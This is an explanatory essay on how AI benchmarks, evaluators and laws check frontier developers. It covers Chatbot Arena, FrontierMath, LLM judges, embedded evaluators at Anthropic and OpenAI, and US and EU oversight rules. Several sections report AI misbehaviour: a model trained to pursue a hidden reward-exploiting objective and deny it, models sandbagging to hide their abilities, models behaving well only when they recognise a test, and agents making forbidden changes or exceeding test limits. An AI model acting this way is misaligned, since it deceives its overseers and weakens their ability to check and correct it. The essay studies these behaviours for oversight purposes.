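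A ranking can mislead even when its questions are sound if companies can choose which results the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes are used to score each model, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64 per cent of the time.

In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 model appeared near the top of a leaderboard based on users' votes. Meta had customised this version to please voters, and it differed from the one the public could download. The leaderboard's operator published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version, which ranked far lower. The operator said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

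Later that month, researchers from several universities and Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, published a wider criticism. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had tested 27 versions. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several models themselves and found that a company could gain even from submitting identical versions.

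Entering several identical copies of a model can raise a company's best score through luck. Suppose a company enters ten copies, and their measured scores typically miss the true value by 10 points in either direction. The highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points too high. With 27 copies, the excess rises to about 20. When the versions really differ, choosing the one people like best is ordinary product development.

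LMArena disputed the claim that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage, The Decoder reported. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the effect of luck on a score soon disappears because visitors keep voting after a model's release. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than ten models at once. It also said it would state openly that all companies may test several versions.

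Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck because they recheck the selected score. They do not address the objection that interested Willison most. A company that can hide its failures has an incentive to keep producing versions until one suits the voters, and the public never learns how the others did. The operator has dealt more firmly with the Llama 4 problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tests is the one it will release. If the two differ, the operator removes the model until it can be retested.

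### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after that announcement, in a revised version of its paper.

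In January 2025, someone complained on an online forum that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. It then emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

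Epoch AI's main practical fix was to set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have. In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and an earlier set of problems, so the lower score is not evidence of cheating. Nobody has shown that the funding changed any result. But for several weeks, readers judged OpenAI's striking score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see the answers.

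### When automatic checkers disagree

Many AI systems now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and someone has to judge whether they did so properly. People cannot read thousands of records, so developers often ask a language model to judge. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared this method with three others on 2,160 episodes. In each episode, an AI agent dealt with a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and could change the company's database.

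One method compared the final database with the correct one. Another had a language model read the conversation and the agent's actions and decide whether the agent had succeeded. A third also gave that model the company's policy. The fourth was a simple rule that checked only whether the task required a database change and whether the agent had made one.

When the language model judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98 per cent of the time. But it agreed with the database comparison on only 56 per cent of episodes, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the comparison failed.

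To find out which checker was right, two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. They judged 55 episodes entirely correct. Im then had models of different strengths judge the full records of these episodes.

| Checker | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct episodes failed, out of 55 |
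|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Database comparison | 0 | 9 |

The strongest model caught every forbidden change when it was given the policy, but it also gave failing grades to most of the agents that had done nothing wrong. It had become stricter but no better at telling good conduct from bad. Adding more judges like it might not help much, because language models often make the same mistakes.

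The simple rule's results look impressive partly because its input included whether each task called for a change. A company using the rule would have to specify this for every type of request. The rule also doesn't check what the change was, so it passes an agent that books the wrong flight. There were only 11 forbidden changes, which is too few for precise comparisons.

Even the human judgements used as a reference were uncertain. Im and a colleague agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 74 per cent of cases, even after meeting to settle on a criterion. None of the four main methods did better on that question than a rule that always answers "yes".

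Im also tested safeguards in which another model checked a change before the agent made it. These did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and the logs of individual episodes suggest one reason. In one episode, the safeguard rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, repeatedly citing a lack of confirmation of the order's status. The status appeared 950 characters into a record, but the software passed on only the first 800 characters of each record. Im found a similar fault in the software that prepared files for the human labellers and fixed it before they began.

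### Searching for a fault that somebody planted

The cases so far involve errors that somebody eventually noticed, so they are little help in estimating how many remain. A better way to measure detection is to hide a known fault in a model and see who finds it, as Rahman's contract does with inspectors. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, did this with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective.

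The model's objective was to exploit flaws in the automated scoring system that developers use to train models. It had learned from invented documents that such systems reward odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it does not belong. It then adopted these habits, including some its trainers had never rewarded, and usually denied having this objective.

Four teams had three days to investigate a model that they knew might have a worrying objective, but they did not know what that objective was. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

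The exercise had only four teams, so it cannot show how much each kind of access contributed. The training data was especially revealing because it contained documents describing the odd habits, which a team could search for. A model that acquired a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data. Still, the result gives evaluators a good reason to ask for more than a customer's access. It also matters for interpreting the METR and Redwood review of the Hugging Face incident, because those reviewers could not run the main model at all.

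A later exercise shows that deeper access is not always enough. In December 2025, researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a game in which one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on a test than they could. A second team could not reliably identify which ones.

Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging ones convincingly imitated a weaker model. Examining their internal workings looked more promising but was also unreliable. Further training worked best, and even a single correct example of the task was enough to restore the hidden ability. However, this training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Evaluators need to settle that question if they want to know whether a model is deceptive, though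 they may not need to if they only want to know what it can do.

As with any test that uses planted faults, a team might become very good at finding objectives that researchers know how to create and still miss one that arises another way.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test can pass it by behaving well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

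Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the records from one large set of automated tests. That figure may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing this down. Both studies involved models much weaker than those of late 2026, so their rates should not be taken as current.

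A fall in how often models say they might be in a test is not necessarily reassuring, because they may still be able to recognize one. In a 2026 study, the UK AI Security Institute examined whether models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could tell tests from real use when the researchers asked them directly.

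A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when the model passes. Suppose one model in ten would misbehave in real use, and a test exposes 90 per cent of these bad models. A model that passes then has only about a 1 per cent chance of being bad. But suppose bad models recognise the test four times in five and behave well whenever they do. The test then exposes only 18 per cent of them, and a model that passes still has about an 8 per cent chance of being bad, only slightly lower than the 10 per cent chance before the test.

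A model may mention that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. To find out whether Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals they associated with that suspicion. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that its good conduct had depended partly on recognising the test. Outside evaluators cannot run this kind of experiment without access to the model's internal workings.

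Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that such models weaken disclosure, the usual remedy for secrecy. A developer can publish every test result and still leave the public misinformed if the model behaved differently because it was being tested. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on one person's ratings of six oversight systems. It is most convincing for tests of behaviour. Disclosure would still help with a faulty answer key or hidden funding, as CritPt and FrontierMath suggest.

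### Evaluators that publish their corrections

Some evaluators keep a public record of their own mistakes. Epoch AI runs many benchmarks independently of the companies that make the models, and its *SWE-bench Verified* includes a dated list of changes. In February 2026, for example, Epoch AI recorded that it had fixed an error in how it counted tokens for some models. In March it changed the tools it gave to some OpenAI models and noted that it did not expect this to affect earlier scores. The versions are numbered, so readers can check which set-up produced a given result.

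METR has published corrections that changed its headline figures. It is best known for estimating the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2026 it announced that a statistical setting had inflated its estimates for recent models, and cut the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

In 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. It tried to repeat the study with newer tools, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. In February 2026 METR reported that these problems made its new results unreliable and that it was changing the study's design.

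Such records are as hard to compare as the PCAOB's deficiency rates, because a long list of corrections may mean more mistakes or a more thorough search for them. Corrections also depend on what outsiders can see. FutureHouse could check Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers were public. When a government institute or a contractor tests an unreleased model and reports only to the developer, the tester and the developer may be the only ones able to find an error in the report.

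## Who AI developers and evaluators now answer to

Until the autumn of 2026, frontier developers decided which outsiders could examine their models, what they saw and what they could publish. OpenAI, for instance, invited specialists to test for particular dangers, review its methods or try out a model in their own field. METR worked on similar terms when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. The reviewers relied on that report alone, and Anthropic could cut any passage of their review or stop its publication. Anthropic cut nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers may still have worded their review more gently because they knew Anthropic could block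 it.

### Moving evaluators into the building

In September 2026, amid continuing reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar promise that month. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*,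 2026). Such a pledge has little effect until a contract specifies what the evaluators may see and publish.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), backed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, proposes minimum terms for contracts between AI developers and the evaluators they host. Under its terms, evaluators would have full editorial control. No frontier developer could own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Each developer would host several evaluation organisations, which would be free to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.

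Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees work in the company's offices, on its laptops, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of these categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

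OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo specialises in scheming, in which AI models covertly undermine their developers in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Under the terms in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. They will also examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI has accepted that Apollo may publicly explain the agreed limits on its access.

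Six people working for four months is a large improvement on the Hugging Face review, for which three people spent six days at OpenAI. Amodei promised evaluators ongoing access, but Apollo's pilot has an end date. METR relies on donations and uses the developers' models for free. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its evaluators, so either company can let the arrangement lapse.

Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's role seems to conflict with the open letter's condition about other business, because Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint group in December 2025 to sell Anthropic's models to large companies.

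### What METR has published about Anthropic

An exchange before the October terms shows that an invited reviewer can find a real fault. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in a May review that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers.

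METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests. A reviewer who checked only that conclusion would have found nothing to correct. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and published separate reviews of the original and the expected revision, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

METR wrote about the subject again in November, this time after seeing a private version of the August report and much other internal material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give a company time to prepare, so noticing late that it has been crossed is a serious error even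 if no harm follows, and one that few companies would choose to publish about themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion piece on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, gave readers less information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

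Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, since a good account of how to speed up AI research would be worth a lot to a rival. But METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several reasonable interpretations, and the public cannot tell whether another evaluator would have read it differently. Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing anything by showing the same material in confidence to a second organisation, which could check METR's work and state its own conclusion.

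Deep access has not replaced the older kind of review either. Four days later, METR (2026) released a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. The tests relied on ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic. METR wrote the draft, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final version. Within one week, METR's name appeared on documents produced under very different terms, and readers need to check the note on independence to judge how much weight to give each one.

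### Whether an evaluator inside the company can check it

The case for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that outsiders miss things when they see only a finished model. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. The facts support this, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Many dangers also depend on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do after an alert. Tests are also less reliable when a model recognises them, and an evaluator who can read records of the model's everyday work has a way round this.

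These arguments show that testing finished models is not enough. It is not yet known whether embedding evaluators in AI companies works better, and Apollo Research, which wants to do this work, has an interest in the answer. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) nevertheless warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns.

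In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a newsletter writer who uses the name SE Gyges answers no and regards the idea as close to a sham. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by a foundation backed mainly by investors in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that somebody intended the money to reach METR but concedes that this is unproven.

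Ties and money are reasons to expect an evaluator to be lenient, but they are not evidence that it has been. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it has not been lenient, but they are not conclusive. Gujarat's auditors became more truthful when the rules for paying them and checking their work changed, so METR's good character is a poor substitute for rules that would work even with a worse evaluator.

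Evaluators can sample agent runs, so the objection about numbers is weaker than it looks. If one in every 100 runs contains misconduct, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such run. Six people can read that many, provided they draw the sample themselves and can recognise misconduct. For the same chance of catching misconduct that occurs once in 10,000 runs, they would need a sample of about 30,000 and would have to leave most of the reading to an AI model, with the problems METR had in the Hugging Face review.

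SE Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can dismiss METR whenever it likes, and nobody has a good reply to it. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The office arrangements are similar, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. METR can question Anthropic's staff, judge their answers and damage the company's reputation, which makes it a forum in Bovens's sense, but it is not an outside authority. Anthropic seems to accept that contracts alone are not enough, since it aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

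Dependence can also limit evaluators without any threat. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separate control over a test's questions from control over the computers, data and model access needed to run it. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that people who designed a test but relied on others to run it never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and METR is far better equipped than most of these projects. But METR's staff at Anthropic can likewise choose their questions, while the company owns nearly everything they need to answer them.

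They also need employees who are willing to talk. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, including METR's contact, may make others more careful, although the company denies abandoning its safety commitments.

An auditor compares conduct with a standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's Hugging Face review, argues that no such standard exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to refute. She would rather make the evidence public so that researchers can work out the standards. The November redactions show how difficult it will be to get that evidence published.

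Apollo proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims that an evaluator can confirm or refute. This works only for some claims. An evaluator could establish today whether a company's monitors cover every internal use of a model. But it is still an open research question whether the next model would resist being switched off, so an evaluator who certifies an answer is only giving an opinion.

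### What the law requires

American legislators have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organization (IVO), which a public authority approves to assess AI systems against set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues describe the state of the main American measures in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo a check | Who approves the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency |
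| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | The same agency runs the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody; companies may volunteer | The Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No named body; auditors must be competent and financially independent |
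| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | The largest frontier developers, every six months | The US Department of Commerce |

Of the four laws enacted so far, only the one in Illinois requires developers to give outsiders access, and that requirement does not start until 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act would go further, but it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for IVOs, which the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete.

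The schemes are least developed in what happens after a bad finding. In California, a developer that expects one can choose not to request an evaluation. Connecticut rewards good findings by letting a verified company use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, which encourages companies to take part but also to look for the most lenient approved body. Kalkar and colleagues describe a duty to undergo assessment in Illinois and under the federal bill, but no automatic penalty for failing it.

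A draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress specifies when the government could act, but sets a very high threshold. An evaluation would have to find an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that more common harms fall far below this threshold. Most of the warning signs that matter for correcting errors also fall far below it. For example, an evaluator who had noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI's staff were letting a suspicious test continue could not have reported anything that met the threshold.

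Another federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An evaluator could then publish a harsh finding without fear that a rich developer would sue. But if an evaluator wrongly passed a model through carelessness, people harmed by the model would have no claim against the evaluator.

European law has stronger powers behind it. The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the Union, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and Meta refused. Future of Life Institute (2025) explains that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks, unless they have shown that a model is about as safe as another already assessed, or they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable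 efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators. Developers choose their own evaluators, who must meet the code's requirements for expertise and security.

The European Commission's AI Office stands behind the code. Under the Act it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. Of all the bodies that help check frontier developers, the AI Office comes closest to the outside authority described in the third claim. How well it finds errors will depend on its staff's competence, which a statute can do little to ensure.

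### An authority with the power to stop a model

The United States government has already removed frontier models from use without any of this legislation. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

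No embedded evaluator could have done this, and the power would be valuable if a model were really dangerous. It is also the power most open to abuse. An official could use it against a company that had displeased the government, and without seeing the evidence, the public could not tell whether an order was a response to danger or a punishment. The order did not change any finding about the models, so it was less harmful to knowledge than dropping samples in Flint. But a developer that fears losing its best product for three weeks has a reason to withhold doubtful test results from officials.

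The same department would license IVOs under the FRONTIER AI Act. An evaluator licensed by the department might hesitate to call a model safe soon after officials had ordered it off the market. Congress could separate the two jobs, for instance by having a body whose members serve fixed terms issue the licences. It could also require anyone who stops a model to publish reasons that a court can review.

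### Who checks the evaluators

Outside evaluators have also had accidents. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. Later that month, METR (2026) described two attacks on itself. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive and treated both attacks as near misses. An attack could do more harm when an evaluator knows a developer's secrets, which is one argument for keeping the work on the developer's own machines.

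Evaluators also set rules for themselves. METR has a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any it cannot remove. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* commits the organisation to excluding anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and to refusing work that would misrepresent its results. These rules are sensible, but each organisation judges for itself whether it has kept them.

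Kalkar and colleagues propose moving that judgement elsewhere. A designation and oversight body, inside or outside a government agency, would decide who qualifies as an IVO and keep checking that they still do. Before testing began, the IVO would record its question, its methods, the exact version of the system and the evidence it needed. If the company objected to a request, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. Anthropic would lose its current power to settle disputes in its own favour, at least those over access.

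An IVO could also conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, so a company could not get a clean result by withholding its worst records. If a company disputed a finding, other IVOs that had no part in the original work would examine it, and any remaining disagreement would stay in the record.

Access needs this kind of protection even when the checker has legal authority. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's state auditor, who asked the unemployment agency for data about an automated system. The agency relied on an outside contractor for such data and could not provide data that was credible, complete and timely, so later audits suffered. METR is in the opposite position at Anthropic, where it has access but no authority.

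The proposal would test evaluators' competence with proficiency tests like those in forensic science, where laboratory staff analyse samples whose contents are already known to the people running the test. An AI version could use models with planted faults, like Anthropic's model with a hidden objective. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has raised a practical obstacle to such checks, EconoTimes reports. Evaluators use inconsistent methods, so their results are difficult to compare, and repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The software around a model also matters, because a weaker model with better tools can beat a stronger one.

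A common fund would pay evaluators, so that none depended on the company it was assessing for its fee. The fund's administrator would choose the panels for disputed findings and pay them from a protected reserve. Gujarat's central pool for paying auditors is an encouraging precedent, but researchers there also assigned the auditors at random. If developers could still choose their evaluators, they could choose lenient ones even with a common fund.

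There are two reasons for caution about the scheme. One is that it needs several new institutions at once, and the few people able to staff them mostly know one another. Kalkar and colleagues themselves cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff share so many friends and assumptions that the field risks becoming a "monoculture". A second panel drawn from the same circle might repeat the first one's mistakes. The other reason is that some of the people behind the proposal work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from a larger market. They want IVOs to assess ordinary uses of AI as well as frontier models, so a system for screening job applicants would need a check even if the same model, used to draft emails, did not. They may well be right, but this would also create far more work for evaluators.

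### What surveys say about demand

Opinion polls suggest that people want outside checks. A 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, 67 per cent viewed the idea positively and 70 per cent called it an important first step. Kalkar and colleagues, who cite these figures, give no sample sizes. Few people had heard of IVOs in 2025, so most of Fathom's respondents were presumably reacting to the survey's description. The Quinnipiac result deserves more weight because respondents were asked to consider slower development and the pollster was not promoting a bill.

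Respondents to a more detailed 2026 survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones were more selective, seeing IVOs as useful mainly where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight fell short. For catching real harms, they rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone. They ranked technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. These polls offer some support for Johnson's view that accountability is a practice that forms when enough people keep demanding it, but none of them measured whether outside checks make AI evaluation more accurate.

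### Detection, diagnosis, repair and outside authority compared

Most of the present arrangements do more to find errors than to get them repaired.

| Arrangement | Detection | Diagnosis | Repair | Outside authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with broad internal access | Good access, but Anthropic can redact what METR publishes | Anthropic decides | No; Anthropic chose METR and can end its access |
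| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, looking for scheming | Covers training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | OpenAI decides | No, for the same reason |
| California and Connecticut IVOs | Only if a company volunteers | Depends on what the company shows | The company decides | The state approves IVOs, but nobody has to use one |
| Illinois audits | Yearly from 2028, for catastrophic risks | Depends on the auditors' access | No automatic penalty | In part; the law compels the audit, but no named body approves the auditor |
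| FRONTIER AI Act, if passed | Every six months, for catastrophic risks | Depends on the IVOs' access | No automatic penalty | Yes; the Commerce Department would license the IVOs |
| EU AI Act and code | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | The AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests | The Commission can require changes and impose fines | Yes |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | Approved IVOs with a recorded plan | An arbitrator settles disputes over access | Retesting after the company responds | Yes, if the new bodies are independent of developers |
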